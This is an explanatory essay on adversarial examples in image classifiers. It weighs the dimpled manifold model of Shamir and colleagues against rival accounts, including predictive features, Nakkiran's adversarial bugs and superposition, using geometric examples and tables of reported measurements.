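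*DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated images, classifies similar operations in the opposite way, treating aggressive resampling and strong blur as changes that push an image off the manifold. Mild resizing might bring a perturbed image closer to the manifold and severe resizing might take it further away, but finding where the effect reverses would require a more accurate stand-in for the manifold.

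Earlier results also make it likely that some off-manifold changes transfer. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found about 25 roughly perpendicular directions that fooled two networks. Pope and colleagues estimated that MNIST has between 7 and 13 intrinsic dimensions, and a surface can't contain more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If that estimate is right, many of the shared directions must have led at least partly off the manifold, but the diffusion-based estimate of about 130 would allow all of them to run along it.

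## What does the dimpled manifold model claim?

Many of the experiments so far suggest that a small step off the data manifold can take an image across the decision boundary, but they don't explain how training puts the boundary so close to the images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021, revised 2022) proposes that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole data manifold, then bends it in shallow dimples so that it passes on the correct side of each training example.

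Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this were not new. Tanay and Griffin had analysed boundaries that pass close to the data, but only for linear classifiers. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and later Stutz, had argued that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. The dimpled manifold model adds a curved boundary and a description of how it forms. For simplicity, Shamir and colleagues consider only two classes and measure distance in the L2 norm.

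### Two pictures of the boundary

The drawing often used to introduce adversarial examples doesn't explain why a tiny change is enough to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, or why the change doesn't look like part of a dog. It shows clusters of red and blue points, one colour per class, separated by a curved line. An attacker turns a cat into a dog by moving it towards the nearest dogs, but the nearest real photographs of dogs are far away.

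Shamir and colleagues place the square inside a cube, as a flat sheet at half the cube's height. The sheet is the data manifold, and the vertical direction leads off it. Red and blue clusters alternate across the sheet in a chessboard pattern. When they trained a network on these points, the boundary ran almost along the sheet, slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them as one might expect.

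The earlier cat-and-dog example can show the same shape in two dimensions. The boundary of F = x₁ + 10x₂ was a tilted line that passed 0.1 above the cats and 0.1 below the dogs. Now put cats at −1, 3 and 7 along the horizontal line and dogs at 1, 5 and 9. No straight boundary separates them, but this classifier does:

F = sin(πx₁/2) + 10x₂

Its boundary is a shallow wave, 0.1 above every cat and 0.1 below every dog. Each animal is 1 away from the boundary along the line, but only 0.1 away vertically. As with the tilted line, a larger coefficient of x₂ brings the boundary closer without changing the classification of any point on the line.

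### How training would produce the dimples

The model makes two claims about training that experiments can test:

1. The boundary quickly moves very close to the data manifold (the clinging phase). It then more slowly develops shallow bumps that put it on the correct side of the training examples (the dimpling phase).
2. The network's confidence develops a steep slope near the training examples, roughly at right angles to the manifold.

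The argument that the boundary clings to the manifold starts with an untrained network, whose boundary has a random position and orientation. Suppose part of the boundary lies well above the manifold and the network classifies everything below it as blue. The blue clusters are already on the correct side, so they have little effect on the boundary. The red clusters are on the wrong side, so each training step lowers the boundary towards them. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the red clusters are correctly classified and training raises the boundary towards the blue ones. In both cases the boundary moves towards the manifold. Shamir and colleagues compare it to a thin sheet of metal that many small hammer blows gradually bend to the shape of the manifold. Once the boundary is close, further training steps push it just past the remaining misclassified clusters, which creates the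 dimples.

This argument assumes that the starting boundary lies roughly parallel to the manifold, so that training moves it mostly up or down. This assumption is more plausible for images than for the cube. In three dimensions, on average only a third of the squared length of a random plane's normal vector is perpendicular to a two-dimensional sheet. For a 128-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the share is 96%.

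The second claim is about the depth of the dimples. In the wave example, the depth is 1 divided by the vertical slope, so a steeper slope gives shallower dimples. Shamir and colleagues argue that shallow dimples make training easier, because the boundary can pass between neighbouring examples of opposite classes without bending sharply. They add that gentle bends produce broad dimples, which cover the gaps between training examples and may help the network classify new images.

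A steep vertical slope doesn't obviously make the task easier. The labels on the line depend only on the sine term, which the network has to learn whatever the vertical slope is. Melamed later worked with other colleagues on the theorems about flat data described earlier, in which the slope off the manifold comes from initial weights that remain after training, so training doesn't need to create it.

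### What the model explains

In the model, adversarial examples are "pseudo-images". All real images of cats and dogs lie on the manifold, but the network also labels vast regions above and below it "cat" or "dog", although nothing in them looks like either. An attacker moves an image a short distance to the boundary and about the same distance beyond it, so that the network gives the wrong label with high confidence. With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary and its own "up" and "down" directions, which are roughly perpendicular to those of other pairs.

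The changes are small because the slope off the manifold is steep, as the flat-boundary formula implies.

Shamir and colleagues say adversarial perturbations look like noise because they are nearly at right angles to the direction of real images of the other class. A random change of length 0.3 to a CIFAR-10 image alters each pixel value by one or two brightness steps, with no visible pattern.

An appendix to the paper complicates this explanation, because part of the noisy appearance comes from the choice of norm. Attacks that limit the L2 norm produce changes that follow the object's outline and surround it like a halo. The even, noise-like patterns in well-known illustrations come from L-infinity attacks, which change every pixel by nearly the full permitted amount, however little that pixel affects the network's output.

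The model would also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate. If training limits the slope in every direction, the dimples have to be deeper to reach the same confidence, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring clusters. The boundary may then miss some small clusters altogether.

### Adversarial training as deeper dimples

Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial training in the same way. Suppose the boundary passes ε below a red image. An attack moves the image down by 2ε, and the network must learn to classify the moved image as red. To pass below the moved image with the same margin, the boundary must drop by about 2ε, to about 3ε below the original. The perturbed images are still near the manifold, so the clinging phase should hardly change, and the main effect is to deepen the dimples.

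Deep dimples also change the direction of the shortest attack. In the wave example, the shortest route to the boundary is straight up or down until the dimples are about 0.64 deep. If they are 1 deep, an attacker can still go straight up, but the shortest route has length 0.83, and about two thirds of its squared length runs along the line towards the other class. This would explain why the changes that fool adversarially trained networks often resemble the target class.

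The paper illustrates the deepening with two small networks that had the same design and starting weights. One was trained on unperturbed points and the other on points perturbed by a single-step attack, and the second network's boundary had visibly deeper dimples. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moves the boundary away from images but also flattens it near them. A dimple that deepened without changing width would instead become more sharply curved.

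Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to a network that learns from deliberately mislabelled adversarial images and still classifies many ordinary images correctly.

### Watching the boundary move

Haldar and colleagues cite the paper as showing empirically that the boundaries of normally trained networks align with the data in this way. The most direct evidence comes from artificial data with one or two intrinsic dimensions, where the whole boundary can be drawn.

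Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 ReLU neurons on each of two datasets, a diagonal line of points in a square and a flat sheet in a cube. They trained for 200 epochs and drew the decision boundary at intervals. In both cases, the boundary moved very close to the data within the first few epochs, then developed gentle dimples that fitted the labels. At the end of training, the gradient at each training point was nearly perpendicular to the data.

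These drawings match the description well and show that the process can happen. But the researchers fixed the output weights at random values of up to 1 in size. With 4,000 neurons and the usual random starting weights, such a network would have a slope of around 10 in every direction before training. The steep vertical slope may therefore result partly from the network's design.

The researchers trained a network on real images from CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two by whether the class number was even or odd. After each epoch, they measured the average distance to the decision boundary by moving 100 random images in the adversarial direction until the network's answer changed. This distance fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant.

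The falling part of the curve fits the clinging phase, but the level part is little evidence for or against dimpling, because the average distance would look the same whether the boundary was growing dimples or had stopped moving. Mickisch and colleagues also saw a different pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where the distance jumped after the first epoch and then kept declining. The two studies used different datasets, attacks and numbers of classes, so either pattern may be less general than it seems.

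### Measurements with autoencoders

To test the second claim on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data manifold with autoencoders. They encoded an image as a list of k numbers, changed each number slightly in turn, and decoded the results. The k small changes in the decoded image define a flat k-dimensional surface that approximates the manifold near that image. The MNIST autoencoder covered all ten digits, but the CIFAR-10 one covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

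They then used PGD to find an adversarial perturbation for each image and divided its length by the length of its on-manifold part. A ratio of 1 means the perturbation lies entirely along the surface, and a high ratio means it is nearly perpendicular to it. A random direction has a ratio of about √(n/k). The table's last column gives the share of the total change in scores that the on-manifold part produced alone.

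| Dataset | Pixel values, n | Code length, k | Measured ratio | Random direction | Effect of on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.68 | 7.0 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.50 | 6.5 | 2% |

The perturbations were roughly perpendicular to the surface, at angles of 74° to 80°, but Shamir and colleagues note that most random directions are also roughly perpendicular to it. The ratio was higher than chance only on CIFAR-10. They suggest that it is low for MNIST because a linear classifier can separate the digits well, which leaves little need for dimples. They don't explain the ImageNet result.

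The small effect of the on-manifold part adds little to this. If the scores are nearly linear and the perturbation follows the gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, which is 1 divided by the square of the ratio. That gives 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured values.

The autoencoders were also imprecise. On average, the rebuilt image was 2.1 away from the original on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The average adversarial perturbation on CIFAR-10 had length 0.3, so the researchers measured the manifold's direction at a point about 26 times further from the image than the adversarial example was. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.0001 for this autoencoder, which would imply a distance of about 0.55. The two figures can't be on the same scale, but even the smaller distance is longer than the perturbation.

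### Attacks confined to the manifold or kept off it

In a second experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected every PGD step either onto the approximate surface or onto the directions perpendicular to it. The table gives the average L2 distance at which each attack succeeded. The last two columns compare the on-manifold distance with the unrestricted distance and with the √(n/m) rule's prediction for a random subspace of the same dimension.

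| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Keeping the attack off the manifold barely increased the size of the change needed, while confining it to the manifold made that change about four to six times larger. This is consistent with a decision boundary that lies just above or below the images but much further away along the manifold.

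It is also consistent with a gradient that has no special relation to the manifold. With such a gradient, preventing the attack from using 128 random directions out of 3,072 would lengthen the shortest attack by only about 2%, and confining it to 128 random directions would make it about five times longer. On MNIST and ImageNet, however, the boundary was closer along the manifold than in a random subspace of the same dimension.

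The CIFAR-10 result is above the baseline, but the attack's step size may have inflated it. According to the appendix, the on-manifold attack moved in steps of length 1.2 and stopped at its first success, so it could overshoot the boundary by most of a step. The projection ratio of 5.59 doesn't depend on the step size and supports a smaller preference for directions off the manifold.

The on-manifold attack closed a loop at the top of a 7 to make a 9, and it recoloured a plane and reshaped its wings to resemble a bird. Off-manifold changes to the same images looked like faint clouds of noise. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were spread over so many pixels that they were too small to see without amplification. Shamir and colleagues take the recognisable features as support for their model. However, a decoder trained on planes and cars tends to produce changes that look like parts of real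 images, so on-manifold changes would probably look more meaningful than noise whatever the shape of the boundary.

### What the revision left out

The 2021 version contained a stronger test of the second claim. The revision dropped this test and moved the measurements on real images to an appendix. The researchers generated artificial images with 3,072 pixel values from 128 random numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. The average of the 128 numbers determined each image's class. A random direction would have a ratio of about 4.9.

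| How the numbers become pixels | Accuracy | Ratio for the first attack step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Polynomials | 93% | 18.1 |
| Sine waves | 94% | 32.8 |

On the two curved manifolds, the attack's perturbations pointed off the manifold far more than chance would predict. They were also much too short to reach other training images. With sine waves, the closest two images in the dataset were about 25 apart, while a perturbation of about 0.5 took an image from at least 90% confidence in one class to at least 90% in the other.

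On the flat manifold, the attack stayed almost entirely within the data. The researchers expected this because one flat boundary separates the two classes, so dimples would bring no advantage. In the revision's flat datasets, however, the classes alternate, so a single flat boundary can't separate them.

The high ratios could have another cause. The sine waves and polynomials fold the manifold many times, so a path along it covers a long distance in pixel space before the class changes. This makes the slope along the manifold small, which raises the ratio even if the slope off the manifold is ordinary. Measuring the two slopes separately would distinguish the explanations, but the paper reports only their ratio.

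### Why perturbations transfer

The main question the researchers leave open is why a perturbation designed for one network often fools another with a different architecture. They hope the shape of the data manifold, which is the same for both networks, will help explain it.

In the three-dimensional picture, adversarial examples transfer because only one line is at right angles to the sheet. If two networks' boundaries both pass just below a red cluster, the same downward step crosses both. But real images have thousands of perpendicular directions. With a 128-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10, there are 2,944, and two boundaries could both cling to the manifold while each network has its steep slope in a different perpendicular direction. If those directions were random, the cosine of the angle between them would typically be about 0.02, and a change designed for the first network would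 have to be around 50 times longer to fool the second. Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between MNIST networks at almost the same length. Something must therefore give separately trained networks steep slopes in similar directions off the manifold, and clinging and dimpling don't determine which directions those are.

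## Does the evidence favour the dimpled manifold model over its rivals?

Most of the evidence that Shamir and colleagues offer for the dimpled manifold model would look much the same if the model were false. Their paper lists three testable claims: images lie on a thin manifold, the decision boundary passes very close to it, and the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. They treat the first as common knowledge and the second as equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. These are not equivalent, because a boundary can be close to an image either by running alongside the manifold or by cutting through it a short distance away. Nearby adversarial examples are also consistent with the rival accounts, so only the third claim or the way training moves the boundary can provide evidence for this model in particular.

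### What a random direction would do

In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a random direction has about √(200/3072), or 26%, of its length inside any given 200-dimensional subspace, so it makes an angle of about 75° with that subspace. If the gradient at a flat boundary points in a random direction, the boundary is about 3.9 times farther away within the subspace than in the full space. An attack can therefore look strongly off-manifold even when the gradient's direction is unrelated to the manifold.

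The table applies this baseline to the dimensions in the paper's appendices. The angles and shares follow from the average ratios that Shamir and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Measured angle to the surface | Random direction | Share of squared length along the surface | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74° | 82° | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80° | 78° | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 80° | 81° | 3.3% | 2.4% |

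CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations pointed away from the surface more than chance would predict, and even there the difference was less than two degrees. The attack distances showed the same pattern.

Shamir and colleagues print the random ratio beside their own and answer that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45°. But a random direction also gives a ratio well above √2.

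They could give a better answer by using their own point that the autoencoders may overestimate the manifold's dimension. This would weaken the test considerably. Suppose the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions, the autoencoder's surface has those 26 plus 102 others, and the gradient avoids the true manifold completely but is otherwise random. About 102/3,046 of the gradient's squared length, or 3.3%, would still lie along the surface. The measured share was 3.2%, so the CIFAR-10 result is compatible with a gradient that avoids the manifold completely as well as with one that only slightly prefers directions off it. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lay along the surface more than chance predicts, so this answer works there only if the classifiers happen to rely on the extra directions.

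Only one result is far above the baseline. It comes from the artificial curved manifolds in the 2021 version, and the folding of those manifolds could have produced it even if the classifier's output did not change unusually steeply in directions off them.

### Two puzzles that don't need dimples

Shamir and colleagues also support the model by arguing that it solves several puzzles. One is why the shortest adversarial changes have similar lengths for different images, which they attribute to a boundary that lies at a nearly constant depth below each cluster. Paiton and colleagues' measurements partly confirm that the lengths are similar. In their standard network, about half of the images had boundary distances between 0.1 and 0.25. But by the flat-boundary formula, the lengths will be similar whenever the leads and gradient lengths are similar, whatever shape the boundary has elsewhere.

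The other puzzle is how adversarial training can work. If an attack moves cats towards dogs and dogs towards cats, the two groups of perturbed images should collide and leave no gap for a new boundary. In the dimpled manifold model, they move in opposite vertical directions and pass each other, so a boundary can still separate them.

A tilted flat boundary explains this puzzle equally well, so the puzzle supports both accounts. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, an attack on x₁ + 10x₂ might move cats from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2) and dogs from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2). An upright boundary at x₁ = 0 still separates the original and perturbed cats from the original and perturbed dogs. Shamir and colleagues themselves write that zooming in between two points of their two-dimensional drawing reveals the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

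### A boundary that starts close

In the revised paper, the curve of boundary distance during CIFAR-10 training comes from a ResNet-50 trained on all ten classes. It shows that the boundary is already close to the images before training begins.

A rough calculation shows why the boundary starts close. The distance from an image x to a plane through the all-black image, with a random orientation, averages about

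0.8 × ‖x‖/√n

The factor ‖x‖/√n is the root-mean-square pixel value, about 0.54 for CIFAR-10, so the distance does not depend on the number of pixels. The average distance is about 0.4, or about 0.2 if the plane passes through a uniform image of the average colour. These figures give only the order of magnitude for an untrained ResNet, because its boundaries are not planes and, with ten classes, the nearest one would be closer still. The average adversarial change for the trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper's appendix had length 0.30, so training left the boundary about as close as a random plane would be.

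On MNIST, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.27 to a random plane through the all-black image, while the trained network's boundary was about 1.01 away. Training may therefore have pushed the boundary away from the digits, as it did at first in Mickisch and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary starts close to the data and attribute this to the high dimension. Their claim therefore rests on the further fall in distance over the first few epochs, which they interpret as the boundary taking on the shape of the manifold. But the distance also falls if the gradient grows faster than the lead, which can happen with a boundary of any shape. They also cite an earlier study of a small network in which the neurons first gained information about the inputs and later about the labels, and they match these phases to clinging and dimpling. That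 study did not measure where the boundary lay, so the match is an analogy.

The drawings of networks trained on a line and a flat sheet are a more demanding test, because the decision boundary could have formed upright walls but instead stayed close to the data. They show that this can happen, but in a small network whose fixed output weights already made its output change steeply in every direction.

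### Kilcher's critique

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a video about the model on 27 June 2021. In the description, he warns viewers that he disagrees with the paper and is only giving his own opinions. He presents a rival picture, the "stretchy feature model", then discusses the experimental evidence and whether the paper has debunked a claim by Ian Goodfellow. Shamir and colleagues cite a lecture by Goodfellow for the older picture, in which an attack moves an image towards the nearest training images of another class.

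Kilcher also links to his replication code, a notebook called *dimple_test.ipynb* (2021), which he created the day before. The description names the rival picture without explaining it and gives no results from the replication. It records early disagreement but doesn't help decide between the two models.

### More direct tests of clinging

A direct test would measure the boundary's orientation relative to the manifold as well as its distance from it. *Persistent Classification* (2024) comes close to this. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point where a straight path crosses it, then measures the angle of the crossing. Paths between two test images and paths from a test image to an adversarial example both crossed at a slant, but the adversarial paths were closer to perpendicular.

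The dimpled manifold model predicts that paths between real images should cross the decision boundary at a shallow angle, because the boundary runs alongside the manifold. But a flat boundary unrelated to any manifold gives the same result. If two images are 20 apart and lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each 0.25 from it, the path between them crosses it at about 1.4°. An adversarial path is designed to head towards the boundary, so it will cross more steeply.

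Bell's (2024) dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, focuses on what he calls the "Dimpled Manifold Hypothesis" and includes the same angle measurement. He develops a theory of how stable a network's answer is under random noise, relates it to curvature, and uses it to form a conjecture about adversarial attacks. He leaves the conjecture to later research.

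An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tests one part of the model more sharply. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images without high frequencies, so every high-frequency direction led off the manifold of the training images. Shamir and colleagues expect training to exploit the "vast perpendicular subspace" by making the network's output change steeply there, but these networks became insensitive to high frequencies.

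The best defence is that the remaining manifold is still curved, so many other directions lead off it, and dimples could form along those. That is possible, but it changes the claim, because training would then build steep slopes only in directions along which the images vary somewhere in the dataset, not wherever there is empty space. The evidence on unused directions is also mixed, since Haldar and colleagues found that a uniform grey border made digit classifiers easier to fool.

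Measurements in arbitrary directions also call for caution because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, a random subspace nearly always overlaps a little with the directions that distinguish the classes. This overlap can hide the difference between directions to which the network is sensitive and those to which it is not. An imprecise autoencoder surface could hide the difference in the same way.

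### Deeper dimples and a flatter boundary

In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, but it flattened the decision boundary in the networks that Paiton and colleagues measured. Both can be true if the dimples become deep enough.

In the earlier wave example, the class changes at a distance of 1 on either side of each image. The table shows what happens at the nearest boundary point, where most studies measure curvature.

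| Depth of dimple | Distance to nearest boundary point | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Up to a depth of 0.64, the nearest point is at the bottom of the dimple, so the measured curvature grows with depth. In deeper dimples, the nearest point is on the side walls, which are almost flat. A dimple ten times deeper than another can therefore have the same measured curvature, and a still deeper one has less.

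Trained networks probably do not reach this depth. Shamir and colleagues found CIFAR-10 boundaries about 1.87 away along the approximate manifold. If we scale the table to that distance, curvature returns to the level of a shallow dimple only when the nearest boundary point is about 1.6 away. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured, a change of length 1 was enough to reach the boundary for 60% of images. This is only a rough objection, because the figures come from different networks and the attack's large steps may have inflated the 1.87.

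The direction of bending is a second difficulty. A dimple surrounds its image like a bowl, so the boundary should curve towards the image along the manifold. Paiton and colleagues found mostly negative mean curvature near images in the standard network, meaning the boundary tended to curve away from them. This doesn't refute the model, because their averages include thousands of directions off the manifold, for which the model makes no such prediction. But their method can measure curvature within any chosen subspace, including one that approximates the manifold, and negative curvature there would be strong evidence against the model.

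Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training hardly changes the distance to the boundary along the manifold. The results of Xiao and colleagues seem consistent with this, since adversarial training protected much less against their generative attack than against ordinary ones. However, the generative attack was strong enough to fool nearly any network, so a moderate increase in distance could have gone undetected.

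### Learning from wrongly labelled images

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues published an experiment that any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then perturbed every training image so that the network mistook it for the next class in the list, classifying birds as cats and cats as deer, for example. They gave each perturbed image its new, wrong label and trained a second network on these images alone. The second network still classified many ordinary test images correctly, even though all the training images labelled "cat" looked like birds.

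Ilyas and colleagues explain this with predictive features, which are faint patterns in photographs that distinguish the classes even though people don't notice them. In their account, the attack adds the target class's pattern to each image. The second network learns to connect the pattern with the label, and ordinary photographs of that class contain the same pattern. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since separately trained networks learn the same useful patterns.

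Shamir and colleagues explain the result with heights above and below the manifold. Suppose all clean images are at height 0, and the first network's "cat" boundary is 1 below the cats and 1 above everything else. The attack lowers the cats to −2, where they are labelled "deer", and raises the birds to +2, where they are labelled "cat". The second network has to put its "cat" boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised birds. If it leaves a margin of 1 in each case, its boundary is at −1 where the cats are and +1 where the birds are. The first network's boundary was in the same place, so the second network classifies clean cats and birds correctly.

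However, the training images don't require the boundary to dip towards the lowered cats, as it does in the paper's drawing. If the other classes stay at height 0 with labels other than "cat", a flat boundary at +1 classifies every training image correctly but puts clean cats on the wrong side. In the paper's account of training, an example already on the correct side doesn't move the boundary. The outcome therefore depends on whether the boundary started above or below the lowered cats, and the picture would have been equally compatible with failure.

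Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary. They associate the faint patterns with directions off the manifold and the features that people notice with directions along it. This can't be right if the manifold is flat, because all clean images then have the same position in the off-manifold directions, and those directions can't help to classify them.

The accounts can both be true if the manifold is curved. The upward direction is perpendicular to a circle at its top but runs along the circle at its sides. Similarly, adding a pattern to one photograph could lead off the manifold even if the pattern varies among other photographs, which would make it useful for classification. Such curvature would also fit the filtered-image experiment, in which the network remained sensitive only in directions along which the training data varied.

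### Perturbations that carry no signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations don't contain such patterns. He attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in steps that each made it more confident in the wrong class and made ten other ResNet-18s more confident in the right one. The perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled a newly trained one.

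He then repeated the experiment with wrong labels. The table's last two columns show how often the second network gave ordinary test images their true label and how often it gave them the label of the next class. Random guessing would give 10% for each.

| Norm and attack | Fooled a new network | True label | Next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
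| L2, PGD | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The second network learned from both the faint patterns and the visible objects when its training images had ordinary PGD perturbations. When they had Nakkiran's perturbations, it learned almost entirely from the visible objects, so it classified cats as deer, which is how they were labelled in its training data.

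This is a problem for the dimple account of the original experiment. Nakkiran's perturbations also carry images across the first network's boundary, so the drawing of raised and lowered images applies to them too and should predict good accuracy on clean images. Defenders of the model could reply that each network is steep in its own perpendicular directions, and that the second network never learned to use the first one's. That is plausible, but they would then need to explain which directions the networks share, a question about transfer that Shamir and colleagues leave open.

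The predictive-feature account is consistent with both rows, as long as it isn't meant to cover every adversarial example. In the reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant it to. They claim that useful but fragile patterns exist and cause part of the vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and predictive patterns, because the second network also learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they also deny that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset.

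Nakkiran's figures fit less well with their claim, in the same reply, that networks trained on the wrongly labelled images follow the faint patterns more than the visible objects. In his replication, that was true for L2 perturbations but not for L-infinity ones.

Nakkiran illustrated his attack by splitting the gradient into an on-manifold part that carries features and a random off-manifold part, and he described the attack as trying to step only off the manifold. He didn't measure the manifold, but if his picture is right, the off-manifold changes are the ones that don't transfer between models and that models learn nothing from. The dimpled manifold model would then describe only these model-specific errors well.

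He also built a case without a thin manifold. The images are all black or all white, with random noise in every pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. The noise spreads the data in every direction of the input space. On a pixel scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can keep the same predictions under any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then altered its prediction for almost every test image.

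The same network had been robust after one epoch. The boundary moved close to the data later, as the network fitted the wrong labels, whereas in the dimpled manifold model it first moves close and then adapts to the labels. The example depends on label noise, which is far more common here than in CIFAR-10, so it shows another possible cause of vulnerability but doesn't show how photograph classifiers usually become vulnerable.

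### More than one kind of adversarial example

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured Nakkiran's distinction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four copies of a network from different random starts, recorded how much a perturbation changed the copies' average prediction, and divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, while a value near 0 indicates an error specific to the attacked network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

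On CIFAR-10, many successful perturbations were bugs when the attack limit was small, but most used shared patterns when it was larger. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the perturbed images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original label about 86% of the time.

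This matters for the geometric measurements because the shortest route to the boundary may often lead to a bug, while a longer attack on the same image exploits a shared pattern. However, the distinction is based on agreement between networks of one architecture, and the researchers expect most cases to lie on a spectrum. They also don't test which kind leaves the data manifold.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition inside the network, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target, and the small errors add up. Gorton and Lewis explain the wrongly labelled images in similar terms to Ilyas and colleagues, since the interfering features are useful.

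They tested this in small networks that squeeze 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then rebuild them. When fewer input features were active at a time, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and only indirectly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features at a time, worked better on the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But robust networks might discard faint detail, which would make their activity easier to rebuild however much their features overlap.
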